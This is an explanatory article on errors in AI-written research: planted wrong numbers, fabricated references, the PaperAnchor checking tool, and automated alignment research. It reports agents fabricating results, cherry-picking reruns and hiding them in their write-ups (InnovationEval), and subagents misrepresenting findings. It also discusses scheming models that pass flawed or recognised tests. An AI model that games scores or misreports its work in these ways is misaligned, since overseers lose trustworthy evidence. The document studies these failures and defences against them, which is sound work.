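The reviewers were Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, from smallest to largest. They wrote 1,374 reviews, nearly all with a score from 0 to 100 for where the paper would rank among a conference's submissions. The table shows how far the average score fell below the original paper's. For comparison, it also shows the typical difference in score between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

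| Reviewer | Typical difference between two reviews | One wrong number | Five wrong | Five deleted | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 2.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 6.3 |

When a paper contained five wrong numbers, more than 90% of each model's reviews quoted at least one of them. When it contained only one, between 57% and 72% of reviews quoted it. Yet five wrong numbers never lowered the average score by more than 3.3 points. This drop is clear in an average over 60 papers, but for Haiku and Sonnet it is smaller than the typical difference between two reviews of the same paper, so nobody could detect it from one paper's score.

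A review can quote a false number without noticing that it is false. The team counted any review that contained one of the false values in its summary, weaknesses or questions, so a summary that merely repeated "84.8%" would count. Reviews of the original papers contained one of these values by coincidence 6% to 14% of the time, so luck is not the main explanation for the quotes, but simple repetition could be. A small pilot gives better evidence that the models can find such errors. When the models saw the original and the altered paper side by side, they chose the original in 88% to 94% of pairs, and their reasons show that they had checked the arithmetic.

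Nguyen and Bagci had planned a different main test before running any reviews. They wanted to know whether five wrong numbers lowered a paper's score by the same amount as five missing ones, to within 3 points. A reviewer that gave every paper the same score would pass that test without reading anything, so they decided to count a reviewer only if its score fell by at least 10 points when they removed all the evidence.

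Opus met the 3-point condition. Wrong numbers lowered its score by about 2.1 points more than missing ones did, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But its score fell by only 6.3 points when the experiments and tables were removed, and the other two models' scores fell by less, so the test was inconclusive under the team's own rule.

The failed control also changes what the small drops mean. Haiku gave papers almost the same score whether or not they contained any experiments, so its mild response to five wrong numbers reflects a general insensitivity to evidence rather than a special tolerance for wrong numbers. Opus lowered its score about half as much for five wrong numbers as for the loss of every experiment and table, which is arguably a harsh penalty given how little its scores vary.

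It is also debatable how much a few small contradictions should lower a paper's score. A human reviewer might treat them as typing errors, ask for corrections and leave the score unchanged. That works if someone reads the comments, but a system that uses only the score will lose most of the information in the review.

AI reviewers may find errors of reasoning even harder to detect. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) tested several automatic reviewing methods on papers whose results, interpretations and claims were inconsistent with each other. These flaws had no significant effect on the reviews.

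The planted numbers were fairly easy to catch, because the paper still contained the true value or enough information to work it out. When a faulty script produces a number, the table, the text and the abstract often all give that same number. That may be one reason the AI reviewers at Agents4Science missed most of the fabrications that FabScore found.

### False references that stay in print

A false number in print can't be corrected until someone notices it. The closest large study of this problem counted false references rather than false numbers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led the study, which appeared in The Lancet in May 2026. According to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part, the team checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 references to publications that do not exist,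 in 2,810 papers.

The rate of false references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, according to 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview with Topaz. The share of papers affected is smaller because some papers contain several false references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives that share as one in 2,828 papers for 2023 and one in 277, or about 36 per 10,000, for the first seven weeks of 2026. The worst case Topaz describes is a 2025 cancer paper in which 18 of the 30 references checked were false.

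The true rates are probably higher than the audit found. According to Practical Neurology, the audit covered only references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. A nonexistent publication has no identifier of its own, so the audit could find a false reference only if the reference carried a wrong identifier. The team estimated the checker's precision but not its recall. Topaz puts the checker's accuracy at 91%, based on independent human review.

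The audit also can't show how many of the references came from language models. The sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have cleared review. But paper mills (companies that sell fake papers) and authors who invented references themselves could also have contributed.

At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Since the rate had risen so fast, many of these papers must have been fairly new, and some publishers may not have known about the problem. That share will probably fall now that the audit is public. A false reference is one of the easiest errors to check, because anyone can search for the title. Checking a number usually requires the data and code, so false numbers could easily stay in print longer.

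Topaz began the project after preparing a commentary for a journal with a chatbot that put a false reference in it. Topaz knew the risk and had checked the references, but missed the false one. The journal's editor caught it.

False references were about 57% more common in review articles than in other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, and authors often use AI to help summarize the literature. Reviews also have more influence because doctors and clinical guideline writers rely on them. Some of the false references have already spread to systematic reviews, which try to gather all the good evidence on a question. Topaz did not track patient outcomes and does not claim that the references have harmed anyone.

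### One wrong number in a meta-analysis

A reader who looks up a false reference will find nothing there. A false number can do more damage, because reviewers of the literature may use it in a calculation. In a meta-analysis, they combine the results of several trials into one estimate and give more weight to the more precise trials. The usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, and

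pooled estimate = sum of (weight × effect size) / sum of weights.

Suppose four small trials of a treatment found effect sizes of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.20. Each trial has a weight of 1/0.20² = 25. A fifth, larger trial found an effect size of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.10, so its weight is 100. The pooled estimate is

(25 × 0.05 + 25 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.15 + 100 × 0.06) / 200 = 0.08.

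Its standard error is 1/√200, or about 0.07, and the 95% range runs from −0.06 to 0.22. The treatment may do nothing at all.

Suppose the AI agent that wrote up the fifth trial typed 0.60 instead of 0.06. The pooled estimate rises to 0.35, with a range from 0.21 to 0.49. The treatment now appears to work, although every other number in the analysis is correct.

The size of the shift is the error multiplied by the trial's share of the total weight:

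0.54 × 100/200 = 0.27.

False precision increases the effect of an error like this. If the fifth trial had reported the same standard error as the others, it would have had a fifth of the weight, and the same typing error would have moved the estimate by only about 0.11. An agent that invents a result with a small standard error therefore gives that result extra influence on the estimate.

Another common method allows for the treatment really working better in some trials than in others. It weights the five trials more equally and gives an estimate of about 0.23, with a range from −0.04 to 0.50. An analyst could see from the wider range that the trials disagree, and a careful one would probably also notice that one result was far from the rest and go back to the paper. But the analyst would find the same 0.60 there, and might not notice a less extreme error at all.

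### What conferences ask for

Conferences have responded to AI-written papers and reviews partly with rules that make people responsible for errors but don't help anyone find false numbers. ICLR's 2026 policy holds a human author accountable even if a language model produced all of the research. Reviewers must disclose any use of a language model and bear the consequences of its false statements. ICML's *LLM Policy* lets authors choose between two sets of rules for how their reviewers may use language models. Under both, reviewers are responsible for the full content of their reviews.

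Access to the code would help more. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook 2026* refers to a checklist for submissions. In earlier years, NeurIPS used this checklist to encourage authors to share their code and data, but let them answer "no". Luo and colleagues go much further, recommending that conferences require and audit both the code and the logs of AI-run research.

For references, some conferences already do more than ask for a promise. ACL requires every citation to be real and desk-rejects papers that break the rule, which means rejecting them without a full review. Its reviewers found many false references in 2026 but missed many others. In final checks on papers that had already passed review, the organizers found over 100 that cited literature that does not exist. Software flagged suspicious references, and human experts confirmed each one. This works well because whether a reference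 exists is a narrow question that a person can settle quickly.

Auditing code is harder, as Agents4Science found when it had Claude Code examine submissions in 2025. Its *Code Audit Report* (2025) rates one submission, *BadScientist*, as high risk because the submitted files contained no experimental results, which the team had put in an outside repository. That criticism was fair, but the auditor also faulted the team for using GPT-5 and o3, which it wrongly treated as unavailable from OpenAI. *BadScientist* later won a best paper award at the conference.

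## Recomputing each number while the paper is written

If a paper is checked only after it is finished, an agent may already have repeated a wrong number in the abstract and drawn conclusions from it. Nguyen and Bagci built PaperAnchor (November 2026) to check each number as soon as an agent types it.

### A few lines of code behind every number

PaperAnchor works with Claude Code. Whenever the agent adds or changes a number in a paper, it must also write a recipe, which is a few lines of Python that calculate the number from the raw data. For the photo classifier in the first section, a recipe could look like this:

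```python
def test_accuracy():
    rows = load("results/predictions.csv")
    right = sum(row["label"] == row["predicted"] for row in rows)
    return 100 * right / len(rows)
```

The agent puts an invisible tag after the number to link it to the recipe, and adds a line describing what the recipe computes. After every edit, a program reruns the recipes and compares the results with the text. The program uses no language model, and on most papers it finishes in about a second.

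A number passes if it satisfies three rules:

- The recipe's result must round to the printed number. The recipe above returns 87.5 if the classifier got 175 of 200 photographs right, so "87.5%" passes.
- The recipe must read raw data. It has to open at least one file outside the paper's own folder. None of the files it opens may be a prose note, or be new or different since the writing session began. Without this rule, an agent could type a number into a new file and cite that file as evidence.
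- The recipe may not contain the printed number or round its own result. Without this rule, a recipe could open a data file, ignore its contents and simply return 84.8.

In the published example, a sentence gives an accuracy of 84.8%, but its recipe returns 81.8421, so 84.8 fails and 81.8 would pass. The agent gets a message with the line number, the recipe's value, and instructions to make sure that the recipe computes what the sentence describes, then correct the sentence, never the recipe.

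Nguyen and Bagci ask the agent for a recipe because the agent can identify the calculation it intended. A program that sees only the finished paper has to search the repository for a matching value, and a repository can hold hundreds of thousands. When they altered every decimal in papers from ten repositories, 91% of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files, compared with 95% of the real ones.

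### Mistakes that agents made on their own

To find out what errors such a check has to catch, Nguyen and Bagci had agents write papers from ten research repositories with public raw results. The agents, running Claude Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, revised a first draft over four rounds and added or changed 1,192 numbers. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 then separately recalculated a random sample of 300 of these numbers.

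Both models marked 13 of the 300 numbers as wrong, which gives the 4% error rate in the first section. Their labels differed on another nine. The sample included 85 numbers that at least one model classified as a setting or a convention, not a result. Without those, the error rate is 13 out of 215, or 6%.

The agents computed nearly all of their new numbers from the data, and most of the errors were small slips:

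- One agent rounded 15.04 up to 15.1.
- One reported 48 episodes out of 200 as 48 percentage points, when the correct figure is 24.
- One gave a reduction of 6.8 where the data give 5.9, because it had used a different set of runs.
- One counted 14 data series, although two of them were variants of others.

A reader of the paper would be unlikely to notice any of these errors. A wider check confirmed 32 errors, and about half were already in the first draft and the agents had repeated them.

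Like the agents in Lee and colleagues' study, these had real data to start from, which probably helps explain why they invented so little.

### Searching, auditing and recomputing compared

Nguyen and Bagci tried three ways of finding these errors. A lookup searches the repository for a stored value that matches the number and its context, an audit agent reads the finished paper and recalculates the numbers itself, and PaperAnchor runs the recipes. Two members of the team recalculated 122 of the 300 numbers by hand and found 16 errors, including two that both models had missed.

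| Checker | Errors caught (of 16) | Correct numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 3 | 8 |
| PaperAnchor | 14 | 27 |
| Sonnet audit, listing errors only | 4 | 0 |
| Opus audit, flagging numbers with at least a 6% chance of being wrong | 12 | 10 |
| Opus audit, flagging numbers with at least a 50% chance | 9 | 3 |
| PaperAnchor or the 6% Opus audit | 16 | 31 |

The lookup did badly because agents often calculate values that nobody had stored. It flagged many of these values even though they were correct, and it missed wrong numbers that happened to be close to a stored value.

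PaperAnchor caught slightly more errors than the best audit but raised more false alarms. The table exaggerates the difference in false alarms, because the 122 numbers included every correct number PaperAnchor had flagged but only some of those it had passed. In the full sample, PaperAnchor flagged 24 of 193 correct numbers and the 6% Opus audit flagged 16. On that sample, the stricter Opus audit caught 11 of 13 errors with no false alarms, but Opus had also helped determine which numbers counted as errors.

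So a strong audit agent finds errors about as well as the recipes do. The recipes' main advantage is that they can run after every edit at almost no cost. A false alarm also does less harm while the paper is still being written. In at least 14 of PaperAnchor's 24 false alarms, the recipe was missing, unfinished or had read a prose note, and an agent can fix such problems immediately.

### A check that waits to be called

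The main experiment tested when and how the check should run. Nguyen and Bagci made three papers from each of eight repositories and planted up to six errors in each paper. Of the 138 errors, 96 were flattering errors, which improved a result of the paper's own method by 6% to 13%, and 42 were slips in the last digit. An agent running Sonnet 5.5 then revised each paper in response to an AI review that asked for more analyses. The team repeated this with seven arrangements, starting from the same 24 papers each time.

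| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Numbers added per paper | Agent turns per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 30.6 | 7.1 |
| Check available if the agent calls it | 2.96 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Random refusal of edits | 2.71 | 12.1 | 16.5 |
| Audit by Opus at the end | 0.12 | 38.9 | 14.0 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 13.4 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits with failing numbers | 0 | 12.6 | 19.9 |
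| Number inserted from its recipe | 0 | 12.8 | 7.8 |

Without a check, the agent corrected 61 of the 138 planted errors while it dealt with the review. Telling it about the check made almost no difference, even though its instructions contained the same rules and a command to run them. When the check ran automatically, no planted errors remained in any paper.

The random refusals tested whether rejection alone makes an agent more careful. A program refused about 14% of edits that touched numbers, without checking them, and told the agent to make sure the numbers followed from the data. This removed few errors, so the agent evidently needed to know which number was wrong and what the right value was.

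The final audit left three errors in the 24 papers, and the difference between that and zero could be due to chance. But the audit needed a second, larger model, whose turns are not in the table. It also led the agent to change 14 numbers that were correct according to their recipes. Thirteen of those changes were in one paper, where the auditor's choice of which models to count differed from the recipes'.

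Refusing an edit worked no better than sending a message afterwards, and took more than twice as many turns. PaperAnchor therefore sends messages by default.

Agents also added far fewer numbers when they had to write a recipe for each one. Nguyen and Bagci consider this a good trade-off for a results section. However, an agent could also leave out a useful analysis because the recipe is too much work, and the experiment did not measure how useful the missing numbers were.

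The check was bound to flag every planted error, because the team had first removed every tag whose recipe didn't work. The zeros therefore show only that agents act on a correct message. The evidence that the recipes catch natural errors is the 14 out of 16 in the hand check.

Nguyen and Bagci were also testing their own tool, on only eight repositories and with models from one company. They wrote down their main comparisons before the run, which makes it less likely that they picked flattering ones afterwards. But they had to rerun the random refusals because the first version never refused anything. In early runs the check sometimes failed without warning the agent, for example by exceeding its time limit, and a user could easily have mistaken this for a pass.

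### Orders to protect the headline results

In the main experiment, the agent had no particular reason to defend a flattering error. Nguyen and Bagci therefore repeated part of the experiment with a note from the paper's supposed lead author. The note said that the headline results would get the paper accepted, and that no number about the paper's own method could become less favorable. Correcting a flattering error would mean disobeying the note.

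With automatic messages or refusals, the agent still corrected all 96 flattering errors and did not change any recipe to fit a false number. When the check was available only on request, the agent corrected 53, compared with 54 without the note.

This is encouraging, but the automatic message also included an instruction to correct the text if the recipe was right. The agent may have followed the more specific or more recent of two conflicting instructions. Nguyen and Bagci acknowledge that an agent trained to get papers accepted might defend its results harder.

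The writer model mattered only when the check was optional:

| Writer | Papers | Errors left per paper, optional check | Errors left per paper, automatic messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 24 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 2.96 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Haiku is the smallest of the three models but left fewer errors than Sonnet. It also took about 38 turns per paper, compared with Sonnet's seven, so effort may have mattered more than ability. The team did not record whether Haiku and Opus ran the optional check, or test them without one, so it is unclear whether offering the check reduced their errors.

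An error also counts as removed if the agent deletes the number. Under automatic messages, Opus corrected 39 of its 46 planted errors and deleted the numbers containing the other seven. Deletion prevents a false claim, but the reader loses a result that the data could have supplied.

### Numbers that code inserts

Researchers had tools for recomputing numbers long before AI agents wrote papers. With knitr or Quarto, an author puts code in the sentence where the number should go, and the software inserts the result each time it builds the document. If the data change, the number changes too, and nobody can mistype it. A program called showyourwork extends this to a whole article and its figures.

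The last arrangement in PaperAnchor's main experiment works the same way. It left no errors and took slightly fewer turns than the automatic messages. Nguyen and Bagci recommend it for sections with many results, although the automatic messages are the default.

Some authors still type numbers by hand but carefully document where they come from. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) does this in an appendix. A script prints the main results from saved analysis files, and a separate script checks the counts in one table. Another table gives the source and rounding rule for many of the numbers. This makes the paper much easier to check than an ordinary one, though readers still have to do some of the checking themselves.

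*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an early system for AI-written papers that instead links each number to its source. The system labels every number in the analysis output, and the language model must attach the right label to each number it writes. For a new value, such as the difference between two results, the model writes a formula and the system does the arithmetic. A reader can click on a number in the finished paper and follow links to the formula, the table, the output file and finally the lines of code that produced it.

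The model must also write "[unknown]" instead of guessing when a number is missing, and the system then abandons the whole paper. This is drastic, but it removes the reward for filling the gap with a plausible figure.

Papers with traceable numbers could still be unsound. The system wrote ten papers on topics it chose, using health survey data or records of Twitter interactions among members of the US Congress. The tables in all ten correctly reported the output of the analysis, but two papers contained serious mistakes. One drew conclusions that went beyond its analysis, and the other analyzed the data wrongly.

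When Ifargan and colleagues asked the system to reproduce published studies, 10% to 20% of papers with simple goals had major errors. The rate was 90% for a broader goal that involved comparing more models. Two or three short comments from a person were enough to fix this in the three runs where the team tried it. The system ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes. The team made most of these papers before it added the links, but links would not have prevented analysis errors.

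### Locked lists of results

Another approach is to let an agent write only numbers that appear on an approved list. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a registry of every value its experiments produce, which the writing agent can read but not change. The system fills in the tables from the registry before the agent starts writing. Once the draft is written, the system checks it and rejects the paper if the abstract or results contain a number that is not in the registry. Elsewhere in the text, it replaces such a number with a visible placeholder.

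The team tested the registry by removing it. On ten topics, the number of papers that scored at least 5 out of 10 for quality rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no record of the experiments. Ten topics is a small sample, but the result illustrates how invented numbers can raise a paper's score.

The registry can also stop an agent from writing a paper without results to support it. In a separate set of runs, 11 of the 13 failures occurred at the drafting stage, typically because the experiments had not produced usable measurements. Without this barrier, an agent might have made up the results.

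A registry, like any search for matching values, can accept a real value taken from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most unsupported numbers in the AI-written papers they checked were of this kind. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by matching numbers within each experimental condition. The registry can also reject a correct new calculation if nobody stored the result, whereas PaperAnchor would accept it with a recipe.

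*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, by World Bank researcher Solatorio (2025), proposes a related check for chatbots that quote official statistics. The model must link each number to a database entry, and the software that displays the answer marks the number as verified only if the two match. A number without a link can still appear, but unmarked. The model cannot fake the mark, because the display software adds it. But the strictness of the check depends on the rounding rule. If the database gives economic growth as 5.7%, a rule that rounds to whole numbers will verify "6%".

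### A chain of evidence for every claim

Papers also make claims about methods, earlier research and conclusions. *ScientistOne*, from a team at Google Cloud, describes a system that tries to tie all of these to evidence. The system first outlines the paper and tags each factual claim with a pointer to a log entry, a score file or a reference. A program checks that the evidence exists and that the main score is right. A language model then looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and the system drops or softens whatever it can't support. It checks the claims again after writing the paper, because rewording can introduce new errors. A later system, *EviGraph* (2026), also checks and repairs its chains of evidence during the research.

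The Google team ran ScientistOne and four other systems on five computing problems and audited the 75 papers they produced. In one test, the team reran each paper's solution and compared the score with the one reported. The scores matched in 12 of 12 papers for ScientistOne and in 5 to 11 of 12 for the other systems. With so few papers, the 95% Wilson interval for ScientistOne's match rate runs from about 76% to 100%.

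The AI Scientist v2 matched in only five. In four of its seven failures, the writing model had taken a score from a different experiment. One paper reported 25.39, for example, but its accompanying solution scored 22.79.

AutoResearchClaw also matched in only five, despite its registry. Many of its failures had technical causes, such as missing files or a different version of the scoring program, so they don't show that it invented results. But one paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had calculated this total for its own use and then presented it as the benchmark score. A registry offers little protection against this kind of error, because the number is in the output.

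The comparison deserves some caution because the team was testing its own system and had to adapt the others to these problems. People confirmed the failures the audit found in scores and references, but nobody systematically looked for failures it had missed. One of ScientistOne's 15 papers described a search guided by a language model, although the code never called one.

### What a correct calculation can hide

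PaperAnchor can pass a wrong number when the recipe correctly computes the wrong quantity. An agent wrote that there were 14 data series instead of 12, and the number passed because its recipe also counted 14. The other error that PaperAnchor missed in the hand check had the same cause. A person might notice the mismatch by reading the line that describes the recipe, but the program doesn't compare that line with the sentence.

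PaperAnchor also accepts any data file that existed before the writing session. If an agent had already run the script that adds noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85 and saved the output, a recipe could average the saved values and confirm the paper's 85.5%. The speed test in which one method had eight processor threads and the other had one would also pass, because the ratio of the two times was correct.

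Liu and colleagues report a case in which their system compared eight ways of choosing a model from a small dataset, and all eight had an error of exactly zero. A built-in check warned that the results were identical, but the system wrote the paper anyway. The registry accepted the zeros because the experiment had produced them. When humans guided the system on the same topic, its results differed between methods.

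A program can recompute a laboratory result only if someone has recorded the measurements properly. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook used by both people and AI agents. In six of its studies, only 13 of 26 stored values matched the outputs the researchers compared them with. For another study, an autonomous agent recorded 14 inputs but no results. The paper recommends linking each stored number to its source file and version, or to the formula that produced it.

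Some false claims contain nothing to recompute. PaperAnchor ignores whole numbers below 10, so it would not flag the error if an agent claimed nine runs after doing eight. It would also ignore the false statement that some measurements agreed "to within a few percent".

Claims that go beyond the data are a more common problem. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) used PaperAnchor in a larger system of 30 agents that write a paper together. Two people checked 618 numbers in five finished papers and found only one error, in a paper by a single agent working without the system. But that agent's papers contained 358 of the numbers, so it also did well, and the result is weak evidence about whether the checks helped.

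The reviewers found overstatement more often. One paper by the 30 agents opened by claiming that mislabeled training data makes "linear classifiers" less accurate, but the study had tested only one type of linear classifier. Nguyen and Bagci then had the system list what each study had not tested. With that list, its auditor caught four of the five exaggerated sentences, up from three, although the team had seen those sentences before designing the change.

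## When AI agents do research on AI safety

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it is safe, and AI agents now produce some of the evidence. In alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, agents already build test environments, monitor other models' output for bad behavior and try to improve alignment scores. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect agents to take over more of this work as they improve.

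People who use an image classifier will probably notice if an agent has overstated its accuracy, but if an agent understates how often a model sabotages its users' code, the developer may learn the true rate only after the sabotage has caused damage.

### Results that experiments can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people should try hard to automate alignment research despite this danger, because making very advanced AI safe could take a huge amount of work and there may be little time to do it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that success depends heavily on how well people can evaluate the results, and he sorts research by the method of evaluation.

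The easiest work to evaluate is what Carlsmith calls "number go up", where the aim is to improve a clear measure, such as how rarely a model cheats on coding tests. Normal science is the next easiest. In one experiment, models trained on insecure code became misaligned in other ways too. Other researchers can repeat such an experiment, propose a different explanation and test its predictions.

Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can only think and argue about it. One example is whether 40 good test results are enough to show that a model is safe. A developer may answer this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case could reach the wrong conclusion even if every number in it were correct.

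Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds. Experiments on AI models are fast, and researchers can look inside the models as well as observe their behavior. The agents could then help with conceptual research by testing ways of evaluating it. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps them find the mistakes.

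Carlsmith also concedes that mistakes in alignment research can do more harm than mistakes in research that makes models more capable. A developer can repeat a training run that fails because of a bug, but may not get a second chance if a safety case has a serious flaw. A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that revenue from AI eventually shows whether capabilities research worked, but only fallible human judgment can show whether alignment research did. Alignment research might therefore be inherently harder to automate, however much effort people put into it.

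### Ten tests with the same flaw

In response to plans like Carlsmith's, Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. The model might then behave well only because it knows about the test, and the number in the paper would be correctly computed but misleading.

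Combining many results into one judgment raises another problem. Suppose that a model is as likely to be scheming as not, that a safe model passes every test, and that a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten in a row, so a model that passes all ten has only about a 0.1% chance of being a schemer.

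Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any scheming model pass. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that a model with ten passes is scheming becomes 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. More tests with the same possible flaw would barely help, because even an unlimited number could not bring the figure below 9%. Agents built on the same model may well produce such tests, since they share training data and habits.

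*Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The four supporting claims are weaker, with two using the term "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons. But one relies on experience with earlier models and another on tests of the current ones, and both would be weaker if models often behave better because they recognize a test. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

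Bowkis and colleagues' argument is mostly theoretical. They cite many errors by current models, but nobody has measured whether AI-written alignment research contains more undetected errors than human research after the same review. Human researchers also share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team, with an agent's help, tries to find them.

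### No failures in 50 trials

The result of even a single safety test can look more certain than it is. Suppose an agent gives a model 50 chances to sabotage a piece of code. The model never does, and the agent writes "Sabotage rate: 0.0%".

If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no sabotage in 50 trials is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is

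p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

So the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.8%. The Wilson interval from the first section runs to about 7.1% because it is two-sided. For larger tests, this one-sided upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

A failure rate reported as "0.0%" implies that the true rate is below 0.05%. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 trials without a failure. If an agent ran only 50 trials and saw no failures, "0 of 50" is a much more honest way to report the result because it shows the sample size.

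The upper bound is also too low if the test misses some failures. If the program that reads the model's output detects only 80% of sabotage, the bound rises to 7.3%. Repeating scenarios can cause a larger error. An agent could easily produce 50 trials by writing ten versions of each of five scenarios. If the model behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, the test has only five independent trials, and the bound is about 45%.

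Comparisons can mislead too. If an older model failed two of 50 trials and a new one failed none, a paper might say that the new model "eliminates" sabotage. But if the two models were equally safe, both failures would come from the older model by chance about a quarter of the time.

### The best of many runs

An agent can also make a method look good by running it repeatedly and reporting the best result. Agents did this in InnovationEval, an experiment that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared their methods with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

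Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after Epoch adjusted for its slower training and removed gains outside the rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

When the agents struggled to make progress, they reran almost identical training runs, which can raise the best score by luck. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). In its final write-up, it mentioned them only briefly and only for some measures, while Sol did not mention its own reruns in its final write-up.

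If the scores of equally good runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten will be about

1.54 × 0.5 ≈ 0.8 points

above the true average. The factor 1.54 is the average highest value among ten draws from a standard bell curve. For two runs it is 0.56, and for 100 runs it is 2.51, so the first few reruns add the most.

Choosing a different run for each dataset, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues note the agents did, inflates the average score more than choosing one run for all of them. Suppose there are four datasets, and a run's luck on one is independent of its luck on the others. The average will be about 0.4 points too high if an agent picks the single run with the best average, but the full 0.8 points too high if it picks the best run for each dataset separately. In the second case, no single model will have achieved the reported average.

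A researcher can detect the problem by rerunning the chosen method with new random seeds, since luck will not carry over. The logs and the recomputing tools in the previous section would only confirm that the score is real.

InnovationEval tested research on capabilities, but the same habit could distort safety research. Suppose an agent's safety training produces ten versions of a model that each sabotage code 4% of the time, and the agent tests each version 50 times. Each version has a 13% chance of showing no sabotage in its tests, so there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the ten will have a measured sabotage rate of "0.0%". If the agent reports only that version, the safety training will seem to have worked perfectly.

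The write-ups misled readers in other ways too. Both agents described in detail methods that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. GPT-6 Astra, which came out while Epoch was finishing the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It got the highest score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, even though the model had searched the starting code for that name.

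### Agents that gave up their best claims

Agents in another study behaved much better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished conference submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question, from a team that included UK AI Security Institute staff, was about controlling a language model's persona. The other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, and could delegate parts of the work to subagents. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers.

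The team read the records of the runs and all the agents' code. They found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented results. The coordinating agent caught all five, so none reached the final drafts.

The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. After an AI reviewer asked for stronger experiments, the persona agent compared its method with a rival one, using the same amount of training for both. The result overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent accepted the result. Before the study, seven of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would cherry-pick results or keep trying analyses until one worked.

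Five out of five is encouraging, but five cases are very little data. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the share an agent would catch runs from about 57% to 100%. The coordinating agent also had explicit instructions to double-check its subagents, which an ordinary user may not think to give. The count includes only the misreports that the team found.

Both papers were still bad, and the original researchers rejected them. One researcher said the persona results seemed to come from "post hoc choices", made after seeing the data. The other agent tried several ways to detect changed data, failed, and concluded that no detector of that kind could work. Its reviewer called this a "huge leap". An agent doing safety research would make a similar leap if it ran six tests for hidden goals on a model, found nothing, and concluded that the model had none.

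In the persona paper, the agent trained a model to use a harmless tone and then found that the model took no harmful actions. The agent's own final review called this result "close to definitional", because there was little reason to expect harm in the first place. Even if the result is accurate, it provides almost no evidence about safety.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that reran experiments for better scores in InnovationEval. This time the model recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. One possible reason is that Epoch had asked for a method that beat a baseline in InnovationEval, whereas the agents in this study could write a paper about a failure. The two studies used different tasks and instructions, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. If it is right, a developer could reduce selective reporting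 by accepting negative results.

### When the score measures safety

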